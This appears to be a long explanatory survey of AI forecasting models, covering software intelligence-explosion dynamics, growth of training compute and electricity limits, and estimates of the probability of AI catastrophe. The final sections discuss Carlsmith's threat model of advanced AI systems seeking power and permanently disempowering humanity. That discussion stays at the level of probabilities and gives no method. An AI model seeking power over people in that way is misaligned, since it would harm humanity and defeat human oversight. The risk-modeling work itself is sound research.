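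Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), represents the economy more fully. When AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and investors can put part of the increase into chips and research. Investment therefore depends on what happens in the model, although expanding quickly costs extra.

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organization, where he studied a narrower loop that involves only software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start when AI can do all AI research and ask how much AI could improve through better algorithms alone. Their answer depends mainly on the first jump in research speed, the returns to further software research, and the distance to the limits of efficient computation.

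An outside input is a quantity that the modeler supplies and the loop does not change.

| Model | Stocks | Flows | Outside inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Chips; quality of software and hardware | Research progress; purchases of chips | Computing power needed to automate all jobs; growth in spending |
| GATE | Chips; quality of software and hardware; other capital | Research progress; investment | Computing power needed to automate all jobs; cost of expanding quickly |
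| Davidson and Houlden | Software efficiency | Improvements found by AI researchers | Number of chips; first jump in research speed; limit on software |

### When progress speeds up

The software loop is simple enough to solve by hand. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort:

dS/dt = R^a × S^(1 − b)

The exponent a is the return to research effort. If a is 0.6, 1 percent more effort produces improvements about 0.6 percent faster. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

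Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling S then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R grows in proportion to S. Replacing R with S, and writing c for a constant, gives:

dS/dt = c × S^(1 + a − b)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of c × S^(a − b). Each time S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the last. Doublings get faster if a is larger than b and slower if a is smaller.

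When a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the factor is 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. When b is 0.75 instead, the factor is 2^0.15, or 1.11, so each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| a | b | Thousandfold improvement | Millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
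| 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 8.3 years | 32 years |

In the first row, S reaches infinity after seven and a half years, which is impossible, so the equation has to fail before then. This is why Davidson and Houlden include a limit on software.

### Estimates on both sides of the line

Historical data can give the ratio a/b without giving either exponent separately. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a/b equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

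Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly the threshold. They give no error range, though the estimates they cite suggest it should be wide. Companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes to research. Estimates of software progress differ even more. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples and changes only the figure for software.

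| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Ratio a/b | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The last column applies to the present, when AI does only part of the research and progress also depends on how much a better model helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that at a ratio of 1, each additional point must make research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to speed up without more chips or people.

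Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain in engineers' productivity at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about what a 9 percent gain per point produces when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

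Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on which row of the table is right. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the requirement is 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent already exceeds it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the ratio and raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

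Evidence from other fields has not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues found mixed evidence, with a ratio above 1 possible.

The ratio may also change over time. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training would still need about half as much computing power as before, because the other step is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the remaining steps.

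### Can researchers do without more chips?

The software loop assumes that AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed number of chips, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu describe the trade-off between researchers and computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies increase the computing power they use per researcher when salaries rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing.

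If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments, and the condition for progress to speed up is still that a exceeds b. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, and progress speeds up only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

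At a value of exactly 1, the condition is that a times labor's share of research effort exceeds b. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, that share must be above 83 percent. Thomas Kwa's simplified timelines model, published by METR, uses this middle case with a labor share of only 12 to 35 percent, and its software progress is very fast but slower than exponential. The AI Futures Model uses a value slightly below 1. When Kwa asked why, Eli Lifland said that a value of 1 would implausibly let unlimited computing power produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff. Kwa found that result less implausible than Lifland did.

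Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they assumed that research needs computing power in general, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they assumed that it needs experiments close to the size of the leading models. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

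Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought far more of it per employee, so it looks as if they were replacing workers with computing. But leading models grew so fast that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so it also looks as if they could not do without it.

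Whitfill and Wu also report wider standard errors from a simulation, 0.66 and 0.42. Even with these, the 95 percent range is 1.3 to 3.9 under the first assumption and −0.9 to 0.7 under the second. The ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, so the choice of equation matters more than all the reported statistical error.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, from a press report on OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant over time, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

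Chips may also limit progress because some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. If training compute stops growing at 100 units, ability can never exceed 10,000, however good the software becomes.

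### What a probability of fast takeoff means

Nordhaus's threshold for World3 worked similarly, but technology had historically improved four to eight times as fast as it required. Estimates of a/b lie on both sides of 1, so a small change in the data can reverse the forecast.

The assumed growth rate of software efficiency can also greatly change a stated probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 68 percent chance that the true ratio is within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, with errors in either direction equally likely. The chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is then 33 percent if software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 50 percent if it triples and 97 percent if it grows tenfold. A headline probability from such a model therefore mostly reflects the modeler's choice of one uncertain input. It also leaves out the chance that computing power is a bottleneck, which would make the calculation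 irrelevant.

A takeoff can also be fast without crossing the threshold. If full automation immediately made software research ten times as fast, every time in the table of doublings would shrink to a tenth. A thousandfold improvement would take 4.5 months with b at 0.5 and 10 months with b at 0.75. Most people would call both fast, even though progress is slowing in the second case. For the first year, the initial jump matters more than which side of the threshold the ratio is on.

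A probability of AI takeoff is useful only if it specifies an amount of progress and a date. In a METR survey published in August 2025, superforecasters gave a median 8 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and AI experts gave 20 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These figures do not directly conflict, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

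### Evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. Decrypt also reported that the company's index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate.

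Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This help might not speed up the whole process much if experiments still take just as long to finish, so the two statements are compatible. The October report is better evidence about speed because it addressed that question directly.

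OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own in September, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, tracks such inputs separately from outputs such as experiments and an index of model ability. The distinction matters because a company can use far more AI labor without making much faster progress.

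Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A commenter discussing Kwa's post on Anthropic's coding figures reasoned that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck and had taken up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that other work is not such a strict limit or that much of the extra code adds little to research.

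The strongest evidence of a speed-up is still METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could also explain the results from the public models alone. Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. METR also saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

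### An effect that should appear late

Modelers have a reply to findings like Google's. If people must still do some tasks, those tasks hold back everything else, so most of the speed-up should come only near full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit. With L human researchers, an automated share f of the tasks and unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed:

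L / (1 − f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is zero, the limit is L / (1 − f), the same rule Kwa uses. The last column of the table shows the effect on software progress if σ is zero and research labor has an exponent of 0.2, which is near the middle of Kwa's range.

| Automated share | Research capacity, σ = 0 | Research capacity, σ = 0.5 | Speed of software progress |
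|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 2.5 times |

Google's result fits this pattern. If AI handled 12 percent of the work alone, in line with the share of code changes that needed no person, software progress would be only about 3 percent faster. That difference is too small to detect in an index of AI ability, so the result is only a weak test of the models.

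Anthropic's result fits less well. On the assumptions in the last column, AI would have to automate about 93 percent of research tasks to make software progress 1.7 times as fast, the factor forecasters calculated from METR's findings. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, though that figure may leave out a great deal of help on projects that people lead. Either METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, or large effects can appear well before full automation. METR (2026) had already raised the second possibility in a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, objecting that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

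Modelers could also use the reply to explain away any disappointing result, since they can always say that a lab has not automated enough. A fair test would compare AI labor with progress as both change. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days would have roughly quadrupled its research labor, and an exponent of 0.2 would predict software progress about a third faster. If progress stayed on its old trend, then either agents' work is worth much less than people's or extra labor matters less than the modelers assume.

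Another early sign against a self-sustaining takeoff would be that the gain in research productivity per index point stopped rising before it reached the required level. The clearest evidence against the models would be that a lab's software was still improving at the old rate after the lab had automated 90 percent of its research tasks, with its computing power growing as before.

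## Forecasts of computing power for AI

Most models of AI timelines and takeoff treat the growth of computing power as an outside input, so an error in that input carries over into their dates. Forecasters use three measures of computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip stock is the number of AI chips in the world, usually counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. Effective compute, which the timelines models also use, adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips.

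Small differences in annual growth become large within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Over five years, 4-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 1,024, 5-fold by 3,125 and 6-fold by 7,776. Even a forecaster who is sure the trend will continue therefore faces an almost eightfold range. Algorithmic progress adds much more uncertainty. The estimates of software progress underlying the takeoff models compound to anywhere from 98-fold to 100,000-fold over five years.

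### A trend nobody could afford

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is about 11.5-fold a year, or 205,000-fold over five years. Less than two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become too expensive. Growth was already stalling. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend would have produced about ten doublings.

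In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated when the trend in training compute would become unaffordable. At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million to train at the end of 2021, and more than the yearly output of the US economy by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost would still pass US output by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. That was probably far too high, since Nvidia, which dominates the market, reportedly shipped 3.76 million data-center chips in 2023. But the trend is so steep that a tenfold error in the chip supply changes the date when demand would exceed it by only 11 months.

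They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not broken already, and they were right. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the 2018 trend had continued, it would have used about 900 times as much.

They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to rely more on algorithms and less on scale, and they advised the US government to invest in skilled researchers rather than just outspend rivals on computing. Yet GPT-4, released 14 months later, used about 60 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. They had shown that growth of 11.5-fold a year had to end, but not whether it would slow to 5-fold a year or to the 1.4-fold of Moore's law, the historical doubling of a chip's power every two years. In *Projecting compute trends*,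 Epoch AI also expected growth to fall back toward Moore's law, but it has not done so yet.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra combined a compute trend with an estimate of how much computing was needed, in a report known as "Bio Anchors". She wanted to date transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Nobody knew how much training such an AI would take, so Cotra used several reference points from biology. One was the computation in a human brain, adjusted for how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another was all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She weighted these and projected when developers could afford the result. With steady growth, the wait is:

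years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s, which most forecasters now think is much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error using a report card by John Crox, who relied on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. In the table, the 2.8 is the value her other two figures imply. The last row applies the formula to a trillionfold gap, roughly how far she thought AI had to go from GPT-3.

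| | Cotra's forecast | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. About three quarters of her error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a broader task would be slower, and her forecast of a 1.3-fold improvement each year is equivalent to a halving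 every 32 months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become an easy task.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the amount of computing needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Even if so, such an error matters less in the formula than one might expect. At her growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years. Cutting the wait from 21.6 years to 11.7 by changing the requirement alone would have meant lowering it by a factor of about 300,000.

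Nobody can check Cotra's estimate of the compute required for transformative AI until such AI exists. Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's, and got a date of 2030. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that this date fits current opinion, but agreement with opinion does not test the model. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, effective compute would have covered only about seven of the twelve factors of ten, and Cotra's requirement would have been tens of thousands of times too high. Both errors would have made AI look further away than it was.

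Her range was also too narrow. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research pointed out that this was partly because she had entered inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges.

### Four limits up to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) starts from supply instead and estimates the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. The limits are the supplies of power, chips and data, and the delay as signals pass between chips. A model learns from one batch of data after another, and each batch requires a minimum time for these signals, so beyond a certain point extra chips cannot shorten the training.

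| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay | Not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Growth of 4-fold a year would also lead to a run of that size by then. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

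The power estimate began with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A training run in 2030 that followed the trend would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, leaving it at about 200 times that of Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

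US data centers had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 by 2030 at 15 percent growth a year. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. One developer might put 26 percent of that, or about 8 gigawatts, into a single training run. The margin over the 6 gigawatts needed is thin because the power left for AI is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If capacity grew by 12 percent a year instead of 15, the developer would have only 5 gigawatts, unless cloud companies diverted power from other customers.

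### Growth since 2024

Training compute is ahead of that path so far. From Grok 4's level, it has to grow only about 3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. But the 5-fold annual growth figure is an average since 2020, and the leading companies disclose little about their newest models, so a recent slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

Chip sales are easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Training compute cannot keep growing 5-fold a year if the supply of computing power grows only 2.5-fold. Developers have made up part of the difference by lengthening training runs 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop being worthwhile. Without longer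 runs, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

Developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. If the two companies start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, they will be using all of it after 5.6 years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, that will happen after 3.4 years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry.

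Epoch AI calculated that 4-fold growth beyond that point would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, about what the US economy produces in a year today. Lohn and Musser made the same argument with an earlier date. The argument shows that 4-fold growth has to end unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, but again it does not show what growth rate will follow.

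### The forecast for electricity

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers' electricity use would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency again projected a doubling, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, and warned of strain on grids. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency does not expect more because grid connections come late and memory, power equipment and packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip) are in short supply. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

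The IEA expects AI's electricity use to triple by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the trend in chip sales. OpenAI's data centers have recently tripled their electrical power each year while quadrupling their computing power, so computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. Five years at that rate would roughly quadruple it. With three times the electricity, AI computing power would then grow about 13-fold by 2030, but if it followed the chip sales trend of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost 100-fold. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has recently, either the IEA's forecast is too low or growth in chip sales will slow sharply.

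### Two ways of being wrong about limits

World3 gave industry a fixed stock of resources without prices or substitutes, so scarcity could only end growth. A plain trend line has the opposite fault because it includes no resource limits. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis includes such limits but leans toward World3's error, because Epoch AI deliberately assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted.

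Developers have good reason to pay for faster growth. Epoch AI calculated that building gas plants to power all their chips would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the hardware, or 40 percent by 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger data centers would take longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes "a scramble for solutions" to the bottlenecks.

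More spending cannot remove every limit quickly, however. A new transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting to connect. The agency thinks better grid technology and new rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them do so in the near term. The cost of renting an AI chip also rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but in the meantime each dollar buys less computing.

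### Limits that fail together

A training run needs power, chips and data at once, so its size depends on whichever is scarcest. The chance that the trend breaks therefore depends on whether these limits are independent. Epoch AI linked some of its inputs with a Gaussian copula, which analysts had also used for mortgage securities. Epoch AI assumed a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because it expected heavy investment in one to come with heavy investment in the other.

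The table shows what such a link does if power and chips each have a 10 percent chance of falling short.

| Link between power and chips | At least one falls short | Both fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Gaussian copula, rank correlation 0.5 | 17% | 3% |
| Always fall short together | 10% | 10% |

A stronger link makes the trend more likely to continue, because shortages are less likely to occur separately. But it also makes double shortages more common, and these are harder to fix, since a developer who finds more power still lacks chips. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it probably understates how often the worst shortfalls would coincide.

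Epoch AI's published list of correlations also seems to contain a mistake. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, which implies a negative correlation between training time and growth in supply. The list gives +0.5 for both power and chips. If the code uses the same sign, the simulations tend to combine scarce supplies with short training runs, which makes the range of outcomes too wide.

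The most important link is money, which Epoch AI left out of the 2024 model. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies like these. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the five were on course to spend more on investment than their operations bring in by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, lenders or outside investors. The IEA warns that growth in data centers is sensitive to the returns investors expect. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, these companies might cut their orders for chips, power and buildings at the same time, much as the holders of LTCM's crowded trades sold together. A boom in revenue would ease several limits at once. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in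 the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed for several more gigawatts of computing.

Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is thus an estimate of what is feasible if investors keep paying. Epoch's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might not hold, along with regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

Limits can also coincide without a common cause. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Fast growth makes such coincidences likely. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it takes 17 months to get from one limit to another that is ten times higher.

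## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers can check a forecast of computing power against chip sales within a year or two, but they can't test an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. No such catastrophe has happened, and, as with rare bank losses, it would take centuries without one to provide much evidence about whether an estimate was right. Researchers instead divide the path to catastrophe into steps and judge how likely each one is, or they ask people with a record of accurate forecasting. The resulting estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than 100.

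### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the path to that outcome into six claims about advanced AI systems. He defined advanced systems as those that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that plan with an understanding of what they would gain from power over people. He gave each claim a probability, assuming all the earlier claims were true.

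| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
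| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third claim especially hard to judge. He expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, but thought competition might push developers to take risks. If the third claim was true, he thought some developer would probably release a dangerous system, unless smaller accidents had already frightened people into acting. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

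He called the 5 percent figure highly unstable. When he used his lowest and highest plausible values, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of six claims can easily produce such a range. Six claims at 46 percent each give about 1 percent, six at 61 percent give 5 percent, and six at 86 percent give 40 percent.

The number of steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never goes above 90 percent will cut an estimate by about two thirds by adding ten steps that seem almost sure to hold. Carlsmith tried a version with three claims, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. But he deliberately kept his figures consistent between the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being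 true, which he thought might add a percentage point or two.

### Correlated doubts

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turned Carlsmith's calculation into an interactive model and included the answers of researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review his report. Multiplying each reviewer's figures gives totals with a median of about 9 percent, though a few reviewers gave no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-part division. Martin and colleagues also fitted a curve to the answers for each of the six claims. They then drew one figure at random from each curve, multiplied the six figures, and repeated this many times.

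The products of those draws had a median of only 1 percent. One likely reason is that the computer drew each figure separately, so it could combine one reviewer's pessimism about the third claim with another's optimism about the fifth. A real reviewer may be consistently pessimistic or optimistic.

The blogger Froolow argued that accounting for uncertainty makes AI look less dangerous. The interactive model reproduces this effect, with the median result falling from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent as the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own figures grows. But Martin and colleagues point out that the average, which is what matters here, barely moves. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent should act as if it were 5 percent.

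The average of a product depends on how its parts vary together:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the average, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. The model of Martin and colleagues sets every covariance to zero, although they thought the real covariances were probably not zero.

Multiplying the average probabilities of two claims can give too low a result when those probabilities are correlated. As a simplified case, suppose the right probability for each claim is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent, so each averages 50 percent. If the two probabilities are always high or low together, their covariance is 0.16, and their product averages 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 instead of 0.25.

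| Which claims are high or low together | Average probability that all six are true |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Three pairs | 6.9% |
| Two groups of three | 13% |
| All six | 27% |

The forecaster is equally unsure about each claim in every row, but the estimate rises 17-fold across the rows. In the first row, more than half of the 1.6 percent comes from the one case in 64 in which every claim deserves a probability of 90 percent.

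Carlsmith's method can handle this in principle, because he asked for the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. In the last row of the table, a forecaster who learns that the first claim is true should suspect that 90 percent is the right figure for all six. The forecaster should therefore enter 50 percent for the first claim, 82 percent for the second, 89 percent for the third and about 90 percent for the others, which multiply to 27 percent. Entering 50 percent every time, without updating, gives 1.6 percent. Carlsmith warned of this error. His third, fourth and fifth claims all depend partly on how hard AI is to control and how carefully people behave, so the error could have affected his own figures, though nobody can say by how much.

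Correlation has the opposite effect if a single failure is enough for catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go right, with the same odds as before. The chance of catastrophe is then 98 percent if the six odds are independent and 73 percent if they are high or low together. Some researchers prefer this version because many companies are building advanced AI and any one might cause a disaster. Others reply that humanity has usually coped without meeting a fixed list of conditions. The choice between the two versions is a structural assumption that matters more than any individual probability.

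*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". Dropping the assumption is hard because modelers must then estimate a correlation for each pair of parameters with hardly any data. Six parameters have 15 pairs, and ten have 45.

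### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Some newer models cover narrower risks, for which at least some data exist. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a research organization. Each calculates the yearly damage as:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

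The team first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, using published reports and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks from two security benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. This took so much work that the team used an AI model to play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

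Murray and colleagues dealt with one kind of correlation better than the 2023 model did, by taking all the figures in each run from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors and another thinks it triples all of them. Keeping each expert's figures together gives combined multipliers of 1 and 81, which average 41. Picking one of the two experts at random for each factor gives an average multiplier of 16.

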